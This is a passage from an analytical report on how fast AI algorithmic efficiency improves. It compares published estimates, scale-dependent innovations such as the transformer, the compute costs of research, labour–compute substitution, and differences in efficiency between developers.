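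The most recent figure is much lower, at about 2.5 times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated it by pooling four earlier estimates, with half the weight on the one from running costs. One of the four is only 9% a year because it leaves out innovations that save more in larger runs.

| Estimate | What it measures | Data | Times a year | Range |
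|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a given loss, pre-training only | 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability score | 179 models, up to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running cost for a given score, without hardware gains | Prices of open-weight models | 3 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%, one science benchmark) |
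| MIRI | Least training compute for a capability already reached | Models from 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%, forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, including post-training | Review of earlier work, February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency on a fixed task | Pool of four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

### How much credit compute gets

Developers have improved their methods and bought more compute at the same time, so analysts have to decide how much of each year's gain to credit to compute. Small changes in that share have large effects on the estimate of algorithmic progress.

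The Rosetta Stone paper shows this well. It assumes that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. The crucial number is k, the gain from more compute with everything else unchanged. To find it, the researchers needed models of different sizes that shared a recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each.

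The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. With unchanged methods, that gain would have required e^(0.55/k) times as much compute each year. The International AI Safety Report says the compute used by the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, so dividing e^(0.55/k) by 5 gives a rough figure for software's yearly contribution.

| Source of k | k | Compute growth needed with unchanged methods | Left for software |
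|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16 times | 3 times |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 26 times | 5 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98 times | 20 times |

This shortcut gives figures close to the paper's own results of 4, 6 and 20 times a year. A modest difference in k changes the result more than sixfold, and nobody knows which value is right for frontier models. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

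A related weakness of the 2024 study is that its formula assumes methods improve only with time, so all developers have equally good methods on any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill argues that this can bias the result in either direction, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula counts some of the methods' effect as an effect of data and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they can lead without it, the formula overestimates progress.

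In Whitfill's simulations, the estimated rate was 16.5% a year in one case and 93% in another, when the true rate was 45%. He also compared the 2024 study's value for β, about 0.04, with the roughly 0.37 that researchers had found in controlled experiments. With such a low value, the study attributes little of the improvement in models to extra text and more to the passage of time. He suggested, as a first approximation, that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold.

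That factor applies to the growth rate in the exponent, so it reduces 2.7 times a year to about 1.12, not 0.3. At that rate, required compute would take more than six years to halve. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the original study attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Still, Ho conceded in Epoch AI's review that the objection could be devastating.

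Ho still thinks efficiency grows several-fold a year, partly because different approaches point to that rate. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, and Whitfill thinks his objection applies to almost every estimate based on models that developers chose to build. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which methods to pair with how much compute. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data and better recipes together multiplied efficiency by about 44 between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9 times a year. The experiment was small and left out post-training, so the rate at the frontier could well be higher. Even so, the result makes a true rate of only 12% a year harder to believe.

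### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's estimate is so high partly because it measures catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model has done. For each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. At the median level, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, halving about every three months. A weighted average gives a 57-fold fall, which MIRI rounds to 60.

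Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is how much more capable better methods make the best models at a given amount of compute. Nobody can observe this directly, since it would mean training a model with old methods and a modern amount of compute. Researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models or rely on a formula like the ones above.

A follower can catch up faster for reasons unrelated to progress at the frontier. It can train on the outputs of the model it wants to match, and it already knows that the goal is possible. The developer it is following may also have used far more compute than necessary.

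Comparing two models can overstate algorithmic progress if the earlier one was trained inefficiently. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of training compute to reach a capability that the best methods of the time could have reached with 20. If a rival reaches it with 20 a month later, the comparison shows a fivefold improvement in a month, although methods may not have improved at all. Something like this happened in 2025, when GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a factor of more than 200 million over a year.

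Many researchers think the developers of two other models, xAI's Grok 3 and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of the index as Grok 3 about a week later, apparently with much less compute. The line for that band has a slope of about 30,000 times a year.

Such models inflate the average less than critics first supposed. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average falls from 57 to 44 and the median stays at 16. Other models are missing because their developers don't disclose enough for a reliable compute estimate. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, and if it used less compute, including it would make the line less steep.

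The bigger problem is that the average combines different situations. Catching up with Grok 3 was a different task from catching up with an efficient model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the rate for one is a poor predictor of the rate for the other.

Even at the leading edge, the estimated rate depends on which models an analyst tracks. The Rosetta Stone paper's central estimate, a factor of 6 a year, is for the most capable models of their day. Its estimate for the models with the best methods for their compute, whether or not they were the most capable, is a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

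### Post-training, benchmarks and data

None of the estimates covers post-training well. The 2024 study excludes it, and a measure based on loss would miss most of it. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, is far more capable than GPT-4o but has almost the same loss, so this method would show little progress between them.

Benchmark scores reflect the gain from post-training, but the compute figures reported with them usually cover only pre-training. This makes a model with heavy reinforcement learning appear to have used less compute than it did. Epoch AI's review puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10 times on science and mathematics benchmarks. It found only one yearly rate for post-training, an informal estimate of 3 times a year from Anthropic. Multiplying that by 3 for pre-training would give 9 times a year, close to Ho's best guess, but Anthropic gave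 no reasoning for its estimate.

Reasoning models also move some of the cost from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed that model with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it was more expensive to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token, and a measure of training compute alone misses that added expense.

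Developers can also train for the benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI converts that gap into algorithmic progress of 2 to 5 times a year, but GPT-3's developers could not have prepared for MMLU, which became standard only later. Ho thinks training for benchmarks calls for only slightly lower estimates, because newer models also do better on tasks outside the tests. He says he can't be more precise.

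The role of data affects how to interpret these rates more than how high they are. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from data. Developers now train on heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it.

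Epoch AI's review finds this explanation largely convincing but not sufficient. Synthetic data and distillation can make measured savings look very large, as with DistilBERT, but some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress. The rest of the progress may come from a few innovations that save more as training runs grow. Ho's 2024 study attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result.

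A cheap imitation of GPT-2 gives a more concrete picture. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Times a year |
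|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.3 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.3 |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.3 |
| All four together | 600 | 2.5 |

Byrnes chose these factors to show that the total is plausible and did not measure them separately. He also says he has no experience training language models. If he is roughly right, better learning algorithms may contribute only about 25% a year to a high overall rate of improvement.

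Byrnes uses the same reasoning against Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that improvements were worth a factor of about 4 a year. That would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years, which Byrnes finds incredible, even allowing for slower progress in the early years. He suspects double counting. For example, a developer might buy more chips, see its utilisation drop from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then bring it back to 60%. The developer may record an algorithmic gain of 1.5, while an outsider sees the same utilisation as before and more compute. Anyone who multiplies the two figures counts the recovery in utilisation twice. Amodei knows far more about his company's training runs than Byrnes does, but he has not published a breakdown that would settle the matter.

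### The rate a follower needs and the rate a leader needs

A follower needs the catch-up rate to estimate when its compute budget will be enough to match the leader's present capability. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must wait for the compute requirement to fall tenfold. That takes 25 months if the requirement falls threefold a year and about 9 months if it falls twentyfold a year, which is MIRI's central forecast. Across MIRI's full interval of twofold to 200-fold a year, the wait ranges from 40 months down to 5. The wait is shorter if the follower buys more chips in the meantime, and longer if it can't learn the newer methods or use a stronger model's outputs.

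A follower gains as much from savings due to distillation and better data as from those due to a new architecture. Followers also benefit from falling running costs. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a fixed benchmark score becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper to reach each year, while the price of running the newest frontier models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. A follower that sells last year's capability therefore faces falling costs while the leader's costs rise.

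A leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so it needs to know how much capability its research will add beyond what it gets from buying more compute. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that with compute held fixed, better software would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the total rate of improvement. That estimate is an average over several developers, but the leader also needs to know how much better its own methods are than its rivals'. If every developer improves its methods at the same rate, the leader's research keeps it in front without widening the gap.

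The two rates can even move in opposite directions. Cheaper distillation would help followers catch up faster but do little for the frontier. A technique that stabilised only the very largest training runs could help the leader push the frontier forward, but it would do nothing for developers too small to attempt such runs. A headline figure such as 10 times a year could stay the same through both changes.

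## Whether better algorithms favour developers with the most compute

Better algorithms change developers' relative positions only if they help some more than others. They could favour the largest developers because some save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, or because smaller developers can't afford the experiments needed to find them. Differences in compute spending are already large. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

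### The transformer's growing advantage

Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much compute LSTMs and transformers need to reach the same loss. The team trained eight sizes of each design on the same kind of web text, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers and from 1.6 million to 11 million for the LSTMs. They put equal effort into tuning the learning rate of each design.

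The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP. It was 26 times as efficient at a lower loss, which corresponds to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its compute efficiency gain grows with training compute, which makes it a scale-dependent innovation.

Most of the smaller improvements since 2017 don't behave this way. The team took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and reversed one improvement at a time. A newer activation function was worth a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding token positions 1.44, and a change in how the network normalises its values 1.87. Newer learning-rate schedules added less than 5%. If these four gains multiplied, reversing all of them would have made a difference of a factor of 3.4, but the measured difference was only 1.3. Removing a part from a design built around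 it probably does more harm than leaving it out of an older design. The older transformer improved with scale at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so these changes seem to be worth about as much in large runs as in small ones.

The other strongly scale-dependent change was Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect instead of testing it, and put the gain at nearly tenfold for a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their estimate of the compute frontier in 2025. At that scale, they extrapolate a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 846. Together, the two changes make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

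A 2026 revision of the paper puts the two measured gains at 7.9 and 29 and lowers the total to 3,360, with a range of 485 to 35,860 under different assumptions. The same two innovations still account for 88% of the total, so the main finding is unchanged.

Much less of this progress would have appeared without the growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's original figures to show that the gain of 21,400 would have been only 155 if developers had kept training at 10^18 FLOP.

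### What happens to a tenfold gap

The gains of 6.3 and 26 imply that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42:

gain = 6.3 × (C / 10^15)^0.42

where C is the transformer's training compute in FLOP. Suppose two developers both switch from LSTMs to transformers, and one has ten times as much compute as the other.

| Developer | Training compute | Gain from the transformer | Effective compute, in LSTM terms |
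|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10^15 FLOP | 6.3 | 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP |
| Larger | 10^16 FLOP | about 16.5 | about 1.65 × 10^17 FLOP |

The tenfold gap in compute has become a 26-fold gap in effective compute. (The match with the efficiency gain of 26 above is a coincidence.) The curves in the revised paper give a 24-fold gap. This is an illustration at roughly the scales the team tested, and it can't be used to estimate how far apart two frontier developers are.

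The 26-fold gap is also measured in the compute an LSTM would need to match each developer's model. Measured in transformer compute, the smaller developer still has a tenth of its rival's budget, and it could catch up by buying ten times as much. But the same shortage of chips now leaves it with a worse model relative to its rival's, because in the revised curves ten times as much compute cuts a transformer's reducible loss (the part that more compute can remove) by 19%, compared with 14% for an LSTM.

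If only the smaller developer had the transformer, it would match a rival with ten times its compute once the gain reached 10, at about 3 × 10^15 FLOP on this curve. In larger runs, it would be ahead until the rival learned the method, and then the rival would have the 26-fold advantage.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The transformers in these experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs less than 10^17. Extending the results to 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating about five orders of magnitude for transformers and six for LSTMs. Epoch AI finds this suspicious, because the relationship between gain and scale could change at larger scales. Even the figure of 26 seems to depend on a fitted curve, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10^16, and no LSTM in the experiments used that much.

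The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning of LSTMs could narrow the gap or slow its growth. Their extrapolated gain for 2017, about 91, is higher than two earlier estimates, one of 60 and one of 20 to 50. Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. A study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, while a study of translation models found little difference between transformers and designs that combined the two.

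All frontier developers now use transformers, so the effect on competition today depends on whether newer innovations are scale-dependent too. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. Forethought points to later studies in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely, with one of sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and another of twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works better at scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. Nobody has published a measurement of how that gain changes with compute.

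Better data, one of the main sources of progress, may instead favour developers with less compute. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small models but became counterproductive with enough compute. This fits Patel and Han's suspicion that careful data selection helps small models most.

### How much compute a discovery takes

A smaller developer could still compete by discovering more algorithmic improvements. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he used the publication that introduced it to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips. His examples include the following.

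| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Speed of the hardware, in trillions of operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Relates tokens through attention | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
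| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less traffic to and from memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

These are tiny amounts by current standards. A single Nvidia H100 chip at full speed could repeat every experiment in the original transformer paper in about 11 hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much compute as those experiments did. ZeRO needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s because its inventors had to show that it worked across many chips. They needed it only for short tests, since they didn't have to train a model to the end. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute in this sense.

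Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the amount of compute used to train GPT-2. The estimate is the same for a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

These compute requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the total required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips become cheaper. If that growth continues, the median innovation in this group will need 10^24 FLOP in 2028. On Denain and Wu's central assumptions, a run of that size costs about $2.2 million, or about 1% of what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year, so a company like Z.ai could still afford many such experiments.

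Barnett counts the experiments that researchers published, so he misses some of the most expensive parts of research, including failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed an innovation at larger scale. He also had to leave out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use but haven't disclosed. His figures are better evidence of the cost of inventing something than of the cost of establishing that it will work in a frontier model.

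Large developers have the clearest advantage in testing ideas at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer whose final runs use 10^26 FLOP can test an idea at 10^25 FLOP with a tenth of the compute of one final run. For a rival whose final runs use 10^25 FLOP, the same test takes as much compute as training its next model.

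Large experiments can also make good ideas easier to notice. Forethought argues that if an innovation is worth a factor of 1,000 at some scale, even a bad implementation will easily beat a well-tuned version of the old method. At a smaller scale, where the innovation is worth a factor of 2, the same bad implementation might lose. Leading developers should therefore be the first to find innovations that help only in very large runs. Others can find them later, as the necessary compute becomes affordable.

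### Whether researchers can replace compute

A developer short of chips could hire more researchers to design better experiments and choose among ideas more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They were interested in whether automated researchers would run short of compute, but the same question matters for competition between human teams. They assume that research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L as follows:

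F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

Suppose a leading developer has 100 units of compute and 100 researchers, and a follower has 10 units of compute. If γ is 0.5, the leader's research effort is 100. The table shows what the follower would need to match it.

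| σ | Researchers the follower needs |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 250 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | No number is enough, and its effort never exceeds 20 |
| Close to 0 | No number is enough, and its effort stays at about 10 |

If σ is 2.58, the follower still has a chance. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. At those rates, 250 researchers in China could cost about as much as 100 in the United States. This comparison assumes that the researchers are equally good, which Epoch AI doubts because the richest developers can hire the best people away from the others.

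To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that developers choose the cheapest mix of chips and staff for a given amount of research. The formula then implies

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a developer should use about σ% more of it per researcher. They fitted this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

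Because useful experiments may have to grow as models do, they then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. This number is research compute divided by the compute used in the developer's training runs, multiplied by a constant because researchers can learn from smaller tests. Compute became much cheaper over the period, but training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero implies that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

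The two results have opposite implications for a developer with little compute, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every developer in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs that year. The two sources may differ because they draw the line between research and training in different places.

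The level of the ratio doesn't matter much if it stayed constant, but a change over time could distort both estimates. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression, and the estimate depends on how headcount happened to move with prices. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

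The second model faces a more basic objection. The largest training runs have probably grown faster than developers' total compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments should have fallen. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and there is little sign that it has. A defender could reply that developers don't need experiments that large. A lab that uses half as much compute on tests as on its final run can run 500 tests at a thousandth of the final run's size, however large that run becomes. Experiments would then still be important, but the ability to learn from small tests could matter as much as a large stock of chips.

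### What scarcity can produce

A shortage of compute may also improve a developer's research. Barnett expects researchers with less compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit smaller systems. Epoch AI cites multi-head latent attention and GRPO, both invented by DeepSeek, as examples of good research by a developer with little compute.

Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs while it writes. In a standard transformer, each attention layer has many heads, which look for different relationships between tokens. For every token, each head computes a key, which later tokens use to judge whether that token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The model stores all these keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value, as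 in DeepSeek-V3, that would come to 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method works differently:

1. The model compresses its internal description of each token into 512 numbers, called the latent vector.
2. It stores this vector and 64 more numbers that encode the token's position. All the heads share them.
3. When a later token needs to look back, learned matrices turn the latent vector into a separate key and value for each head. In practice, DeepSeek merges these matrices with neighbouring ones, so the model never has to write out the full keys and values.
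4. Attention then proceeds as usual.

The model learns the compression during training, so it tends to keep the information that later tokens need. It stores 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768, a 57-fold reduction. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because many other models already save memory by letting several heads share keys and values. A model with eight shared sets of the same size would store 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek's.

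GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. A common older method trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will score. The training algorithm uses that prediction to tell whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. GRPO gets rid of the second network:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, for example 16.
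2. A checker scores each attempt, perhaps with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

If one attempt out of four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets a value of about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the rare success has a strong effect. The group's average replaces the second network, which saves memory and computation. But the model has to make several attempts at every problem, and it learns nothing from a problem on which they all get the same score.

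Because of this last weakness, GRPO can favour a developer with a stronger model. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only 15% of the time, compared with 97% for a model with a 20% chance. DeepSeek developed GRPO to save compute, but on hard problems it may be more useful to a rival that can afford a better starting model.

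Epoch AI replies to the argument from scarcity that an efficient method closes the gap only if it helps smaller developers more than larger ones. DeepSeek published both methods, so its larger rivals can use them too. Epoch AI also points out that many of the most important advances came from the companies with the most compute, but this doesn't show that the advances needed that much compute. The transformer's inventors worked at Google, but they trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Google's wealth may have mattered more for attracting the researchers than for running their experiments.

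The other argument for scarcity is that risks cost less on smaller runs. If a run is a tenth as large, an untested method that ruins it wastes a tenth as much money. But the smaller developer also has a tenth as much money to lose, so the failure hurts it just as badly. It has a stronger reason to gamble mainly if it expects to lose otherwise, as in Cabral's models of leaders and laggards. A leader could also test the same method at the smaller developer's scale, using a tenth of the compute in its own final run, though its managers might not approve.

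## How much of a developer's position comes from its own techniques

A developer with less compute can still match a larger rival if it gets more capability from each operation. People in the industry call this advantage "secret sauce" when it lasts from one model to the next; a more neutral name is developer-specific efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It finds large differences in efficiency between developers, but concludes that the best models owed most of their performance to compute.

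### Separating compute from technique

The team used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and adjusted it so that random guessing would score zero. They estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. They then fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log10(C) + P + D + M

where y is the adjusted score and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50%. P depends only on which of three periods a model came out in, so it captures progress that all developers share. D is a fixed amount for each of ten main developers, measured against a group of small ones. M is whatever remains, and is specific to one model.

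The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A term of size T has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(T/β). For example, the latest period has a term of 0.69, which is equivalent to about 7.5 times as much compute, since 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5. The table applies the main results to a model that would otherwise score 50%.

| Difference | Factor in compute | Added to the log-odds | New score |
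|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress from the first period to the last | 7.5 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Ten times as much compute | 10 | 0.79 | 69% |
| From the 10th to the 90th percentile of efficiency among models from the same developer | 41 | 1.27 | 78% |
| From small developers to the most efficient main developer | 61 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Growth in the top model's compute | 5,000 | 2.92 | 95% |

The last row shows why compute dominates at the frontier. Between the first and last periods, the top model's adjusted score rose from 30% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's techniques and Meta's 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise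 this as 80% to 90% at the frontier.

Techniques matter more for small models. Google's Flan UL2 took 10^23.1 FLOP to reach an adjusted score of about 17%, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored slightly higher with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to that reduction in compute. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, lasting differences between developers explain 14%, and almost half is specific to individual models.

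Because of that last share, one release is a poor basis for judging a developer. If the 41-fold range has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, two models picked at random from the same developer would typically differ about fourfold in efficiency, even after adjusting for their release dates.

### How well the result holds up

The figure of 5,000-fold growth in compute depends on an outside estimate for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI hasn't published its size. That estimate, 10^27.6 FLOP, is 40 times the level that Sam McCandlish said most of Anthropic's 2026 models had stayed below. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of that estimate, compute would have added 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9.

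Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the closed models whose size they had taken from such estimates. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, and compute appears to have added 1.5 out of a total gain of about 1.8. But they seem to have overstated V3's compute by counting all 671 billion of its parameters, when only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives the study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP with all the parameters and about 3.3 × 10^24, 18 times less, with only the active ones. With the same β, the lower figure would mean that compute added only about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the gain. The correction would also raise DeepSeek's estimated efficiency, which is surprisingly low at 2.3 times that of small developers.

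The value of β is also uncertain. Among the 61 largest models from the main developers, ten times as much compute adds only 0.47. At that rate, compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 gained between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Compute is still the largest contribution, but the estimate of shared progress rises from a factor of 7.5 to about 50.

The study also leaves out most of what developers have done since 2024. It excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data doesn't cover the compute they use while answering. When they are included, progress at the frontier depends less on compute, though compute remains the largest factor. For a few months, only OpenAI had shown that reasoning worked in a product, so the study omits perhaps the best example of a proprietary technique from the period it covers.

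Many of the 809 models are variants of the same base model, so there are fewer than 809 independent observations. Most of the results also rest on one benchmark. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the range between models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, so a single test ranks models reasonably well but can misplace some.

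The study's estimates for the leading closed developers are too uncertain to establish much. In the central estimates, xAI is about 13 times as efficient as small developers, OpenAI 10 times and Anthropic 9 times, but none of these ratios differs significantly from 1. The approximate 95% interval for OpenAI runs from 0.2 to 550.

### What Microsoft's 60.5 probably means

Microsoft's estimated efficiency is 60.5 times that of small developers, and Nvidia's is almost the same. Neither company was leading at the frontier. Most of Microsoft's models in this period were from its Phi family of small models, which are trained on unusually selective data. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) describes the first Phi model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained partly on lessons and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Later versions relied more on such synthetic text, and the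 Phi-4 technical report names GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher model.

As with DistilBERT, the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, and here also the compute used to write the lessons. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their developer terms include datasets and teacher models. Training on textbook-style text should also help on a test of academic knowledge such as MMLU-Pro. The 60.5 therefore probably reflects distillation and well-chosen data more than better learning algorithms. Microsoft's researchers argue that they did more than copy, because Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on some science and mathematics questions. That is a fair point, but Phi-4 still depended on the compute used to train GPT-4o.

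Microsoft's advantage also reverses among larger models. Microsoft appears nearly six times as efficient as OpenAI in the full sample, but by the same calculation, OpenAI appears about three times as efficient as Microsoft among the 61 largest models.

Nvidia similarly made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. The original was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than Flan UL2 used, so the 50-fold reduction in compute is available only to a developer that already has a larger model to work from.

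### How much compute each developer has

The study ends just before Meta released Llama 4, and well before Anthropic became a leader in revenue from businesses. For later evidence, outsiders can compare developers' total compute with the rank of their best models. The compute figures below are from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and are given in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals. An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. The last column gives scores that The Decoder reported from the Artificial Analysis index in early 2026.

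| Developer | Compute, end of 2024 | Compute, end of 2025 | Best model's score, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276 to 485) | 1,743 (1,251 to 2,185) | 50 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214 to 775) | 1,583 (1,008 to 2,549) | 48 |
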